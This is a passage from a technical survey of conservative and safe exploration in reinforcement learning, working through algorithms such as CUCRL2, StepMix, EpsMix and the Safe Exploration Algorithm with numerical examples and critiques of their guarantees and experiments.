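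*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) instead limits the share of unsafe choices over the whole run. If measurements are noisy, this limit holds with a probability the user chooses. A clinic can use the limit to work out how many unsafe doses to expect at most, but a dose counts as safe based on its true average effect, so a patient can still have a bad reaction to a safe dose.

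## Finite Markov decision processes: Conservative UCRL2

In a Markov decision process (MDP), an action can leave the learner in a state where even the baseline earns less than usual. A safety test therefore has to account for later rewards too.

### An action that looks safe for one step

Suppose a factory's baseline is to run a machine at normal speed, which earns 0.5 per hour. At high speed, the machine earns 0.6 for one hour and then overheats. An overheated machine earns 0.1 per hour at any speed and recovers with probability 0.1 in each hour, so it stays overheated for ten hours on average. One hour at high speed therefore gains 0.1 and then loses an expected 10 × 0.4 = 4, for an expected net loss of 3.9.

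A bandit test covers only the first hour's reward. With α = 0.1, the floor rises by 0.45 per hour, so an action with a reward of 0.6 passes without any saved budget. More data wouldn't help, because the action would pass even if the learner knew every reward exactly.

The budget first rises by 0.15 and then falls by an expected 3.5, because the overheated machine earns only 0.1 per hour while the floor still rises by 0.45, as if the machine had been at normal speed all along. Returning to the baseline doesn't restore the budget at once. After the machine recovers, the factory needs another 67 hours at normal speed to make up the net loss of 3.35.

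### Four ways to define the constraint

In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon and colleagues mainly study MDPs that never restart, like the factory's machine. They compare four versions of the conservative constraint and reject three.

The first version uses each policy's gain, its long-run average reward per step. The gains of the policies played, summed over the steps so far, must be at least 1 − α times the baseline's gain summed over the same steps. The learner could compute this fairly easily, but a gain doesn't depend on when the rewards arrive. Suppose a policy closes the machine for a 100-hour refit and then earns 0.6 per hour forever. Its gain is 0.6, so this version would credit the factory with 60 during the refit, when it earns nothing.

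The second version compares the rewards actually received, which depend partly on luck. Luck matters more in an MDP than in a bandit because it affects the states as well as the rewards. A machine that happens to stay overheated for 30 hours instead of 10 loses an extra 8 in reward.

The third version uses the expected reward of the whole learning algorithm, averaged over all possible runs. This accounts for both delays and luck, but the learner observes only one run. It could estimate the average by simulating itself many times in an estimated model of the environment. However, the simulations take computation, and the model's error accumulates over the simulated steps. Even if the error per step shrinks like 1/√t, the total error after t steps grows like √t.

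Garcelon and colleagues therefore choose a fourth version. It takes the policies that the learner has actually played, in order, and asks what this sequence would earn on average from the initial state:

E[total reward | policies played] ≥ (1 − α) · E[total reward | baseline throughout]  for every t

The learner chooses those policies based on its data, so the left side varies between runs, and the constraint must hold with high probability. In a bandit, the left side reduces to the usual sum of the expected rewards of the arms played. The learner can estimate the left side from a single run, because the policies played are known and only their values have to be estimated.

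This version does not account for bad luck in the current run. If a machine could overheat by chance at normal speed, and did, the budget would stay the same because the policies played would still earn just as much on average. The factory could then keep exploring while its actual income was well below the floor.

### Gain, bias and the cost of switching policies

The learner needs a policy's bias as well as its gain to estimate what the policy earns over a limited time. The bias of a state is how much more or less the policy earns in total, starting from that state, than if it earned its gain at every step. The span is the difference between the highest and lowest bias. At normal speed, starting with an overheated machine lowers the expected total reward by 4, so the baseline's span is 4.

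Over t steps, a policy with gain g and span h has an expected total reward between tg − h and tg + h. The learner uses the lower limit for its own policies and the upper limit for the baseline. Each switch to another policy can therefore lower the calculated reward by up to one span, even when the new policy has a high gain, so the learner keeps a policy for many steps instead of choosing again at each one.

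The same limits apply to the usual definition of regret in this setting, which compares the learner's rewards with T times the highest gain. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that the optimal policy's expected reward differs from this benchmark by at most the policy's span.

### CUCRL2, step by step

Conservative UCRL2 (CUCRL2) adds a safety test to UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer developed in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2010) for learning without a baseline. Both algorithms work in episodes, which here are periods in which the learner keeps the same policy. The environment doesn't restart when an episode ends.

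At the start of each episode, CUCRL2 does the following:

1. It estimates the mean reward and the transition probabilities for every pair of state and action. The confidence set contains all the models of the environment that are close enough to these estimates.
2. It finds the policy with the highest gain in any model in the set. This is the optimistic policy that UCRL2 would play.
3. It evaluates the same policy pessimistically, by finding its lowest gain in any model in the set.
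4. It computes a lower bound on what the budget would be after an episode with the optimistic policy.
5. If the bound is at least zero, it plays the optimistic policy for the whole episode. Otherwise it plays the baseline for the whole episode.

Steps 2 and 3 both use extended value iteration, which treats the choice of a model as part of the choice of an action. Step 2 selects the action and transition probabilities that give the highest value. In step 3, the policy fixes the action, so only the transition probabilities are selected, this time to give the lowest value.

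Suppose the machine also has a medium speed, at which it earns 0.55 per hour and overheats with probability 0.005. This speed has a gain of about 0.53, which is better than the baseline, but the learner doesn't know that yet. Assume the learner already knows how an overheated machine behaves. Its data on medium speed are consistent with a reward as low as 0.50 and an overheating probability as high as 0.03. The lowest plausible gain is then about 0.41, with a span of 3.1.

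If the episode can last up to 200 hours, the policy could fall short of the floor by 8.5 in that time, plus 3.1 for the span. The learner therefore needs a budget of about 11.5, which takes about 230 hours at normal speed to accumulate. Later, the data may exclude rewards below 0.54 and overheating probabilities above 0.01. The lowest plausible gain is then 0.50, which is above the floor, and the budget needs to cover only a span of 4.

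### The safety test

Write μ₀ for the baseline's gain and h₀ for its span, and assume that the learner knows both. For episode j, let Tⱼ be its length, gⱼ the lowest plausible gain of the policy in it, and hⱼ the corresponding span. Apart from a small computational error, the test is

Σ [Tⱼ · (gⱼ − (1 − α)μ₀) − hⱼ] − (1 − α)h₀ ≥ 0

where the sum includes the proposed episode. For a baseline episode, gⱼ = μ₀ and hⱼ = h₀.

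The inequality printed in the paper has μ₀ where it should have (1 − α)μ₀, although the proof uses the correct factor. Under the printed version, baseline episodes would never add to the budget, so the learner would never explore.

UCRL2 normally ends an episode when the learner has doubled its number of observations of some state-action pair, so the episode's length isn't known in advance. CUCRL2 therefore also limits each episode to at most one step longer than the previous one. If the proposed policy's lowest gain is below the floor, the test uses this maximum length. If it is above the floor, the test ignores the surplus, because the episode might end early.

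The test is stricter than necessary because it subtracts h₀ for every baseline episode, even when the policy hasn't changed since the previous episode. In the machine example, an episode at normal speed adds 0.05 per hour to the budget and the test subtracts 4, so the budget grows only if the episode lasts more than 80 hours. The first episodes last at most 1, 2, 3, … hours. The estimated budget reaches zero only after 160 of them, or 12,880 hours, about a year and a half. If the test treated consecutive baseline episodes as one, this would take 152 hours.

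If the learner doesn't know the baseline's gain and span, it can use an optimistic estimate for the floor and a pessimistic estimate for the rewards it earned by playing the baseline. Garcelon and colleagues call this approach very pessimistic and suspect that better strategies exist.

### What the learner gets from baseline episodes

Unlike CLUCB with known baseline rewards, CUCRL2 updates its estimates during fallbacks. This is easy because it estimates each state-action pair separately, so an hour at normal speed provides the same information about that speed no matter which policy chose it.

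These data also help the learner evaluate new policies. If a new policy differs from the baseline in only one of 100 states, the learner already has data on the new policy's actions in the other 99, provided the baseline visits them. The learner still has no data on an action the baseline never takes. In the machine example, 12,880 hours at normal speed would provide no information about medium speed.

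The published test evaluates each past policy with the model available when the learner chose it. Garcelon and colleagues note that the learner could instead re-evaluate all past policies with its current data, which would usually raise the lower bound on the budget. Conservative UCB does this for its arms. The new bounds are valid as long as the confidence set contains the true model, so the safety argument still holds, but the regret proof fails because it requires that the value assigned to a past episode not depend on data collected later.

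### The regret bound

The bound depends on two travel times. The first is the diameter D, which measures how long it takes to get from one state to another, on average, with the best policy for that trip and the most difficult pair of states. Jaksch and colleagues introduced the diameter because a learner that explores may enter a bad part of the environment and need up to D steps to return. With S states and A actions, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

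34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee expected regret below 0.015 · √(D · S · A · T).

The second is the worst-case travel time Υ, which uses the slowest policy for the trip instead of the fastest. It appears because of the pessimistic evaluation. The learner can assume the quickest route to good states when it searches for the best policy and model, so D bounds the span, but when it evaluates a given policy, it has to account for however long that policy takes.

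D and Υ can be very different. Suppose the machine overheats once in 1,000 hours on average even at normal speed. Running it at high speed overheats it fastest, in one hour, and recovery takes ten hours, so D is 10. A policy that always uses normal speed takes 1,000 hours on average to reach the overheated state, so Υ is 1,000.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of CUCRL2 is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

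D · S · √(AT) + max(1, h₀) · √(SAT) + Δ₀ · n₀

where Δ₀ is the difference between the highest gain and the baseline's, and n₀, the number of steps in baseline episodes, is of order

√(SAT) · (D + Υ + h₀)/(αμ₀) + S²A · (D + Υ)²/(αμ₀)²

Regret grows like √T, as it does for UCRL2, so the constraint doesn't change the rate of learning, but the constants are much worse. For the machine with three speeds, α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a million hours, the explicit formula gives an upper bound of about 11 trillion hours on the time spent in baseline episodes. If Υ were equal to D, it would be about four billion. Even without a safety constraint, the regret bound for UCRL2 is 4.8 million, although no policy can earn more than one million in that time.

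The limit on the number of fallbacks also grows like √T, whereas the limit for CLUCB doesn't depend on T for a fixed δ. Garcelon and colleagues take this as a sign that conservative exploration is harder in MDPs. But the growth may come from their proof, where the bound includes policy switches and the effects of luck over all T steps, although the last failed test depends only on the X steps before it. Over those X steps, both quantities are of order √X, up to logarithms, while the tolerated loss grows in proportion to X. Solving for X seems to give a limit that depends on T only through logarithms. Garcelon and colleagues use this kind of argument for finite horizons.

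They left open whether the worst-case travel time is an unavoidable price of conservative exploration in environments that never restart.

### The finite-horizon version

The problem is much easier if the environment restarts after every H steps. A bad state then affects only the rest of the current episode, and the next baseline episode adds to the budget in full. The constraint has the same form as in bandits, with policy values replacing the arms' expected rewards. If the starting state varies, each episode's values are computed from its own starting state.

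The algorithm, CUCB-VI, adds the constraint to an existing optimistic method called UCB-VI. To find a lower bound on a policy's value, it works backwards from the last step of the episode:

v_h(s) = r̂(s, a) − b(s, a) + Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) · v_{h+1}(s′)

Here a is the action the policy takes in state s, r̂ and p̂ are the estimated reward and transition probabilities, and b is a margin for errors in both. The value after step H is zero. UCB-VI adds b when it looks for a good policy, and the safety test subtracts it.

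The rest of the test works as in a bandit, because the learner doesn't have to deduct a span or predict the episode's length.

With high probability, the number of fallback episodes is, up to constants, at most of order

H⁵ · S²A · L² / (αμ_min(Δ_min + αμ_min))

where L is a logarithm that includes the number of episodes, μ_min is the baseline's lowest value over the starting states, and Δ_min is its smallest gap to the optimum. The denominator is the same as in the bound for CLUCB. Each fallback adds at most Δ_max, the baseline's largest gap, to the regret of UCB-VI. The published proposition leaves out this factor, which can be as large as H, although its proof includes it. Yang and colleagues later proved a tighter bound for tabular MDPs.

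Unlike CUCRL2, the published version of CUCB-VI doesn't use data from baseline episodes. The paper gives no reason for this, and the estimates would be just as valid with those data. The constraint also allows good episodes to offset bad ones. *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) instead limits the loss in each episode.

### Experiments with stock, maintenance and a grid

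Garcelon and colleagues first tested CUCRL2 on a simulated warehouse with space for six units of one product. Each month the manager decides how many units to order before seeing the random demand. An order costs 4 plus 2 per unit, storage costs 1 per unit, and each unit sold brings in 8. The researchers rescaled the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The baseline refills the stock to four units whenever it falls below that level. Its gain is 0.565, compared with 0.603 for the best policy, and its span is 0.651.

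The results are averages over 100 runs of 70,000 months each. CUCRL2 began by playing only the baseline, then alternated between the baseline and optimistic policies, and finally behaved like UCRL2, reaching this last phase sooner when α was larger. In the first 15,000 months, UCRL2 broke the constraint in a significant share of steps, especially for small α, while CUCRL2 met it for every α tested. However, each run covers more than 5,800 years, which is a long time to learn a policy for one product with seven possible stock levels.

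The second problem, with 121 states and four actions, was maintaining a system whose components share a load and wear out. The baseline replaced components according to a nearly optimal rule but took a random action 30% of the time, so its gain was 0.82, compared with the best possible 0.89. With α = 0.001, the tolerated loss over the first 140,000 steps was only about 115. UCRL2 violated the constraint 53% of the time in that period and caused several complete system failures, while CUCRL2 never violated it. The baseline's random actions, which a real maintenance department would be unlikely to take, made this an easier test because the learner could collect data on all four actions while playing the baseline.

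The finite-horizon experiment used a three-by-four grid with a goal and a pit, and episodes of ten steps. The baseline took a path around the pit. With α = 0.05, UCB-VI violated the constraint in 83% of the first 300 episodes. For the full run of about 3,000 episodes, the theoretical upper bound on CUCB-VI's fallbacks is in the hundreds of billions (at δ = 0.05), so it doesn't explain how the algorithm performed.

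The grid also shows that α is hard to interpret after rescaling. On the original scale, the reward is −2 for an ordinary step, 10 for the goal and −20 for the pit. The researchers rescaled these rewards to between 0 and 1, which turns an ordinary step into 0.6. A policy that took ten ordinary steps would have a value of 6. A tolerance of 5% of that value is 0.3, or 9 points on the original scale, almost half the penalty for falling into the pit.

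In the average-reward experiments, the learner re-evaluated past policies, which the regret proof doesn't allow. It also used simplified confidence intervals that don't widen with the length of the run, though the theory requires them to. The results therefore support the general method more than the exact guarantee.

### The ergodicity assumption

The theorem for CUCRL2 assumes the MDP is ergodic, which here means that every policy eventually visits every state from any starting point. This makes Υ finite. UCRL2 requires only a finite diameter, meaning that some policy can get from any state to any other.

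The stronger assumption fails even in simple problems where nothing is irreversible. In the original machine example, a policy that always uses normal speed never reaches the overheated state, so Υ is infinite. The warehouse also violates the assumption, because a manager who never orders runs out of stock and stays out, even though a single order would restock the warehouse. CUCRL2 still worked in that experiment, which suggests that the assumption is stricter than the algorithm needs.

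The assumption also makes the baseline's span seem easier to know than it is. If the machine has never overheated, even years of records can't show how long it takes to recover. The factory would have to get the span of 4, which determines how much budget the learner must keep for recovery, from another source.

Irreversible harm is a more serious problem. Suppose high speed can destroy the machine, and the factory has estimated the baseline's span from records in which this never happened. The test can approve high speed once the budget covers one episode without income. If the machine breaks, the learner returns to the baseline and counts a gain of 0.5 for every following hour, because the test uses the baseline's usual gain. The estimated budget then rises by 0.05 per hour while the true budget falls by 0.45.

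Other researchers use "ergodic" in a weaker sense: for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) argue that even this rarely holds for physical systems, which would break before the learner had explored much. A robot helicopter, for example, can't recover by itself after a crash. They therefore require that, if someone stops the exploration at a random time, the learner can return to its home state with at least a chosen probability.

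The learner must have a single return policy that is reliable enough across the models it considers possible. Suppose the way back is on the left in one model and on the right in another, and both models are equally likely. A way back exists in both models, but the learner doesn't know which direction to take. Deciding whether any policy meets the requirement is NP-hard in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm uses a stricter condition that it can check efficiently. The guarantee also depends on the learner's prior beliefs about the environment.

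SAFEMDP, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), applies SafeOpt's approach to states and actions, and also avoids actions that could leave the learner stuck.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, argue that the usual ergodicity assumption rules out the danger that safe exploration should address. An algorithm that assumes ergodicity may fail catastrophically in an environment that isn't ergodic, whereas an algorithm designed for normal noise often does only slightly worse when the noise isn't exactly normal.

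Their main theorem concerns agents that are guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment. Such an agent must keep trying everything, so with probability 1 it is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it can no longer bring about its own destruction. The theorem assumes that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. It doesn't apply directly to CUCRL2, which has a guarantee only for a much narrower class of environments.

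Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more, and the probability that it does so eventually falls to zero. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, even in non-ergodic environments. Unlike CUCRL2's guarantee, this one doesn't limit the loss during learning, and the mentor has to explore without causing irreversible harm.

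## Finite Markov decision processes: a baseline that binds in every episode

In CUCRL2 and CUCB-VI, the learner plays the baseline early and spends the saved budget on exploration later. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, by Li, Huang and colleagues, rules this out with a per-episode constraint. Every policy the learner plays must meet the floor by itself:

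V(πₜ) ≥ (1 − α)μ₀ for every episode t

Here V(π) is the value of policy π over an episode of H steps, and μ₀ is the baseline's value. The constraint must hold in all episodes with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner receives the floor as a number and doesn't need to know μ₀.

Within an episode, good steps can still make up for bad ones. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* that a limit on each step can be too strict. For example, a drone may use a lot of energy for a moment as long as it doesn't empty its battery.

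Li, Huang and colleagues motivate their constraint with a robot that must not damage itself while it learns to walk. A floor on expected reward doesn't prevent such damage. If the baseline's value is 2.0 and the floor is 1.8, the constraint allows a policy under which the robot earns 2.0 in 95% of episodes and falls over immediately, earning 0, in the other 5%. That policy's value is 1.9, which is above the floor.

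### StepMix, step by step

Their main algorithm, StepMix, looks for a policy between the baseline and an optimistic policy. In each episode it does the following:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities from all past episodes, including those with the baseline. The rewards are known.
2. It works backwards from the last step to find an upper and a lower bound on the value of each action in each state. The optimistic policy takes the action with the highest upper bound.
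3. It forms H + 1 candidate policies. Candidate j follows the baseline for the first j steps and the optimistic policy after that, so candidate 0 is fully optimistic and candidate H is the baseline.
4. It computes a lower bound Lⱼ on the value of each candidate and finds the smallest j for which Lⱼ meets the floor.
5. If j is 0, it plays the optimistic policy. Otherwise it mixes candidate j with candidate j − 1, which failed.
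6. If no candidate passes, it plays the baseline. This happens early on, when the learner can't yet confirm even the baseline's value from its data.

Suppose an episode has three steps and the floor is 1.8:

| Baseline steps | Optimistic steps | Lower bound | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | None | 1.95 | Yes |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 1.90 | Yes |
| 1 | 2, 3 | 1.60 | No |
| None | 1, 2, 3 | 1.20 | No |

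The best candidate that passes uses the baseline for two steps. It differs from the next one only in step 2, so the learner randomises there. It takes the optimistic action with probability

p = (Lⱼ − floor)/(Lⱼ − Lⱼ₋₁) = (1.90 − 1.80)/(1.90 − 1.60) = 1/3

and the baseline's action otherwise. It follows the baseline in step 1 and the optimistic policy in step 3. The lower bound for this mixture is (2/3) × 1.90 + (1/3) × 1.60 = 1.80, exactly the floor.

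This calculation works because the two candidates differ in a single step, so the mixture's value is a weighted average of theirs. Mixing two policies in every step could produce behaviour that neither policy has. If the baseline passes an obstacle on the left and the optimistic policy passes it on the right, a robot that chose randomly between them at each step might start left, turn right and hit the obstacle.

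The order of the two parts also matters. Following the baseline for a while and then acting optimally is never worse than following the baseline throughout. Acting optimally first and then switching to the baseline can be worse, because the optimal policy may lead to states where the baseline performs badly.

The bounds in step 2 are of the Bernstein type, so they depend on the variance of the next state's value. If all likely next states have nearly the same value, the margin is small because it matters little which one follows. A simpler margin would have to allow for the largest possible difference in value. Earlier algorithms for per-episode limits chose a policy by linear programming, which can't be used with these tighter bounds. StepMix can use them because it evaluates its H + 1 candidates one at a time.

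The published margins are still wide. One term in the lower bound's margin is 22H²β/n, where n is the number of times the learner has tried the action in that state at that step, and β is a logarithmic factor that also grows with the number of states. With five states, five actions, three steps and δ = 0.05, this term alone is about 1.4 after 10,000 tries, which is more than the maximum reward of 1 for a step.

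### EpsMix and the average over a random choice

EpsMix, the second algorithm, evaluates only the optimistic policy and the baseline. If the optimistic policy fails the floor but the baseline passes, EpsMix picks one of them at random before the episode and follows it to the end. In the example, the lower bounds are 1.20 and 1.95, so it picks the optimistic policy with probability

(1.95 − 1.80)/(1.95 − 1.20) = 0.2

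Before the draw, the expected reward is at least 1.80. The draw selects the optimistic policy in a fifth of episodes, and in those the learner can guarantee only 1.20. Li, Huang and colleagues therefore describe EpsMix as less conservative than StepMix.

However, StepMix also makes a random draw, which happens during the episode. If the draw in step 2 selects the optimistic action, the learner is in effect following the candidate with a lower bound of 1.60. So StepMix also meets the floor only on average over its own draw. In the example, its possible loss is smaller than that of EpsMix because it changes fewer steps, but one step can be enough to break a machine.

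In a bandit, which has one state and one step, the two algorithms are the same. With Zonlex's figures (0.50 for the current page and a floor of 0.45), this averaging would allow a new page with a lower bound of 0 to appear with probability 0.05/0.50 = 0.1, the same rate as Conservative UCB's one visitor in ten. The per-episode constraint spreads the risk evenly over time, but it gives the visitor who sees the new page no extra protection.

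Li, Huang and colleagues also assume that every episode starts in the same state. If patients arrive in different conditions and the model treats each arrival as a random first transition, the floor applies to an average over patients too.

### Why the order of regret stays the same

With S states, A actions and T episodes, each algorithm satisfies the constraint with probability at least 1 − δ, and its regret is then at most, up to constants and logarithms,

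√(H³SAT) + H³S²A + H³SAΔ₀ · [1/(αμ₀)² + S/(αμ₀)]

The first term has the best order possible without a constraint, which the unconstrained algorithm BPI-UCBVI also achieves. The last term comes from the baseline constraint and grows only logarithmically with T.

To bound this loss, the proof counts the number of episodes, m, in which the learner doesn't play the fully optimistic policy. In each of these episodes, the lower bound on the chosen policy's value is at most the floor, (1 − α)μ₀. If the policy's optimistic steps were replaced with truly optimal ones, its value would be at least μ₀, because acting optimally after the baseline can't do worse than the baseline. The learner's uncertainty in each of these episodes is therefore at least αμ₀, the distance from the floor to μ₀.

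The learner can't remain that uncertain for long, because the chosen policy visits the states and actions that cause the uncertainty. Over m episodes, the total uncertainty is at most of order √(H³SAm) + H³S²A, up to logarithms. This gives

αμ₀ · m ≤ C · [√(H³SAm) + H³S²A]

where C includes constants and logarithms. The left side grows faster than the right, which limits m. Each of these episodes adds at most Δ₀ to the regret, apart from estimation errors that the first two terms already cover.

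The argument requires both positive slack, αμ₀ > 0, and the mixture. If the learner always fell back on the pure baseline, it might never collect data on the actions that made the optimistic policy fail. With α = 0, the mixture can't help because the constraint leaves no room for uncertain actions, and a learner with a deterministic baseline could stay with it forever. If the floor is zero, every policy satisfies the constraint, so conservatism adds no regret.

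Li, Huang and colleagues write that this upper bound matches a lower bound by Yang and colleagues up to a constant. The lower bound, which is for the weaker summed constraint, has αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀) in the denominator instead of (αμ₀)². Even without the term S/(αμ₀), the two bounds differ by a factor of 1 + Δ₀/(αμ₀), which is 3.5 for a slack of 0.2 and a gap of 0.5 and can grow without limit. The claim therefore holds only when the baseline's gap is not much larger than the slack. The explicit constants are also so large that, for the five-state problem with a slack of 0.2, the limit on m in a run of a million episodes is about 3 × 10²¹.

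### Limits on a separate cost

If the constraint applies to a cost other than the reward, the slack also affects the main term. The earlier algorithms DOPE and OptPess-LP have regret bounds of order √(H⁶S²AT)/slack and √(H⁶S³AT)/slack. Their looser confidence bounds explain some of the difference from StepMix, but the factor 1/slack has the same cause as in linear bandits. When the best permitted policy lies exactly on a cost limit, the pessimistic test lowers the reward throughout the run.

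Kitamura and colleagues use a linear model to extend per-episode cost limits to problems with too many states to estimate separately. Their learner plays a known safe policy only while its estimate of that policy's cost is too uncertain, and the number of such episodes grows logarithmically with T. Their regret bound also has the factor 1/slack, and they say it is an open question whether any algorithm can remove it.

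A strict limit also requires more episodes even when it applies only to the policy that the learner returns at the end. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), finding a policy within ε of the best takes about SAH³/ε² episodes if the policy may violate the limit by ε. Allowing no violation multiplies this number by H²/slack², which is 225 for three steps and a slack of 0.2.

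*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) combines cost limits with several competing rewards. Like EpsMix, its method randomly picks either a known safe policy or a new one before each episode. The learner must know the safe policy's costs or estimate them cautiously. If the learner starts without a safe policy, it must first find one, and the total violation is then limited to a constant instead of zero.

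### Learning the baseline from logged episodes

A company may have records of a safe policy but no usable description of it, for example because experienced operators made the decisions. Li, Huang and colleagues first extract a policy from such records with VI-LCB, an existing algorithm that works backwards like StepMix but takes the action with the highest lower bound. An action missing from the records has a lower bound of zero, so the algorithm does not favor it.

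Let V_log be the value of the policy that produced the log. To guarantee that the extracted policy's value is at least halfway between the floor and V_log, the number of logged episodes must be at least

16c² · [log(2HSA/δ)]² · H⁵SA / (V_log − floor)²

where c is an unspecified constant. This holds with probability at least 1 − δ/2, and StepMix or EpsMix then uses the extracted policy as its baseline with the other half of δ. If V_log is 2.0 and the floor is 1.8, the new baseline is worth at least 1.9. The guaranteed slack falls from 0.2 to 0.1, which quadruples the 1/(αμ₀)² part of the cost. The published algorithm also starts the online phase without data, although the log contains observations of the same transitions.

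Xu and colleagues retrain the baseline after each episode on all the data so far, and the next episode must not do much worse than the retrained policy. The standard can therefore rise as the learner improves. They note that no method can both meet this constraint and keep regret low unless the MDP satisfies extra assumptions. In tests on treatments for sepsis and HIV, their algorithm learned about as efficiently as existing ones and significantly reduced violations of the constraint.

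### Experiments with three-step episodes

Li, Huang and colleagues tested StepMix and EpsMix on a random MDP with five states, five actions and three steps. The baseline chose each action with probability proportional to exp(ηQ), where Q is the action's true optimal value and η was 5 or 10. The floor was 2.0 or 2.2 out of a possible 3, and they ran each algorithm ten times.

StepMix and EpsMix both began with the baseline and converged to the optimal policy without violations in all four settings. BPI-UCBVI also converged but violated the constraint in early episodes. EpsMix converged slightly faster than StepMix, and both converged more slowly when the floor was higher.

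The baseline's random actions made this test easy, as they did in the maintenance test of CUCRL2. At η = 5, the baseline still chooses an action whose value is 0.1 below that of the best action about 61% as often as it chooses the best action.

The offline experiments used 5,000 or 8,000 logged episodes and a floor of 2.2. Performance hardly suffered, and more data gave a better starting policy and faster convergence. With c = 1 and δ = 0.05, the theory's formula would require far more data, about 9.7 million episodes, even if the logged policy had earned the maximum of 3.

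The last experiment compared StepMix and EpsMix with DOPE and OptPess-LP on a problem with four states and two actions. None of the algorithms violated the constraint. DOPE was the first to leave the baseline but had much higher regret than StepMix and EpsMix. OptPess-LP never left the baseline, so its regret grew in proportion to the number of episodes. DOPE and OptPess-LP were at a disadvantage, however, because they accept any cost function and do not use the fact that the cost here was 1 minus the reward.

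## Logged data: approving a new policy before it acts

The algorithms so far learn an uncertain action's value by taking it, so someone bears the loss if the action turns out badly. Off-policy evaluation avoids this by estimating a new policy's value from a log of the baseline's choices. This is difficult because the new policy would often have chosen differently.

### Importance weighting

Suppose Zonlex's system chooses between two pages at random, showing page A to 80% of visitors and page B to 20%. The company wants to know how well it would do if it showed each page half the time. It has a log of 1,000 visitors:

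| Page | Visitors | Clicks | Weight (new probability ÷ old probability) | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 400 | 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 | 250 |
| B | 200 | 120 | 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 | 300 |

The weighted clicks add up to 550, or 0.55 per visitor, which is the average of the two click rates, 0.5 and 0.6. This method, called importance weighting, gives an estimate that is right on average if the baseline has some chance of taking every action that the new policy may take. But each click on page B counts 2.5 times, which magnifies the noise. The log has to cover about 2.4 times as many visitors as a direct test of the new policy to be equally precise.

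In an MDP, the log consists of trajectories, each of which is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one episode. A trajectory's weight is the product of the weights of its actions. If each visitor sees ten pages, each chosen in the same way as before, the weight can be as low as 0.009 or as high as about 9,500. The average weight is 1, but a typical trajectory contains two B pages and has a weight of only 0.15. Much of the average comes from rare trajectories that a short log may not contain.

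For one choice, the average squared weight is 0.8 × 0.625² + 0.2 × 2.5² = 1.5625. For H choices it is 1.5625 to the power H, so the variance grows exponentially. The last column below shows how many trajectories it takes to get a standard error of 0.1 if every trajectory earns exactly 1:

| Choices per trajectory | Average squared weight | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 56 |
| 5 | 9.31 | 831 |
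| 10 | 86.7 | 8,574 |
| 20 | 7,523 | 752,216 |

### The Safe Exploration Algorithm

A contextual bandit has only one choice per trajectory, so importance weighting works best there. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, use it for search engines and text classifiers. Their Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA) starts with the baseline in use and does the following in each round:

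1. The policy in use draws an action at random. The learner records the context, the action, the reward and the probability with which the policy chose that action.
2. The learner adjusts a second policy, which is not yet in use, to increase its importance-weighted reward.
3. It computes a lower confidence bound on the new policy's value and an upper confidence bound on the value of the policy in use.
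4. If the lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound, the new policy replaces the old one and starts to collect data itself.

The margin for these bounds comes from *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015). After t rounds it is

7b · log(2/δ)/(3(t − 1)) + s · √(2 log(2/δ)/t)

where s is the standard deviation of the weighted rewards and b is the highest value that a weighted reward can take. In the Zonlex example, b is 1/0.2 = 5. Suppose the new policy always shows page B, so its value is 0.60 compared with 0.52 for the current mixture. If the estimates match these values and δ is 0.05, the new policy passes the test after about 7,200 visitors.

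SEA allows no loss, which corresponds to α = 0, a setting in which conservative UCB would never explore. SEA can still improve on the baseline because the baseline already chooses actions at random and so provides data about other actions.

Jagerman and colleagues also test BSEA, a less strict variant that compares the two estimates without any margins, because many companies deploy new policies this way. BSEA can switch much earlier, but random error is more likely to make it choose a worse policy. If page B's true click rate were 0.4, always showing it would be worse than the current mixture, yet after 100 visitors BSEA would have more than a one in four chance of rating it higher.

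SEA's theorem bounds the probability of deploying a worse policy at any given time by 2δ. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 10% for each test, and SEA runs a test in every round. To limit the total probability to 5% over a million rounds, a user could set δ to 0.000000025. In the example, the wait would rise only from 7,200 visitors to about 35,500, because the margin depends on δ only through a logarithm.

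A more serious problem is that SEA trains and tests the new policy on the same log. The confidence bound is valid for a policy chosen without looking at the data. A policy trained on the log tends to favour pages that got extra clicks by chance, and the test counts those same clicks as evidence for the policy.

### Text classification and document ranking

Jagerman and colleagues ran their classification experiments on three datasets with 10 to 53 classes. The learner picked a class and found out only whether it was correct. They trained the baseline on 1% of the labelled examples, which gave it an accuracy of about 0.4 on one dataset and 0.6 on the other two. The baseline sometimes chose a class at random so that the log covered every class.

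SEA never did significantly worse than the baseline. Over a million rounds on the 20 Newsgroups dataset, it correctly classified about 540,000 more documents than the baseline, and BSEA about 564,000 more. But this was an easy test of safety, because the ordinary online algorithms also started from the baseline and nearly all stayed above it. The one clear exception was an algorithm that explored at random, on a dataset whose rewards were almost pure noise.

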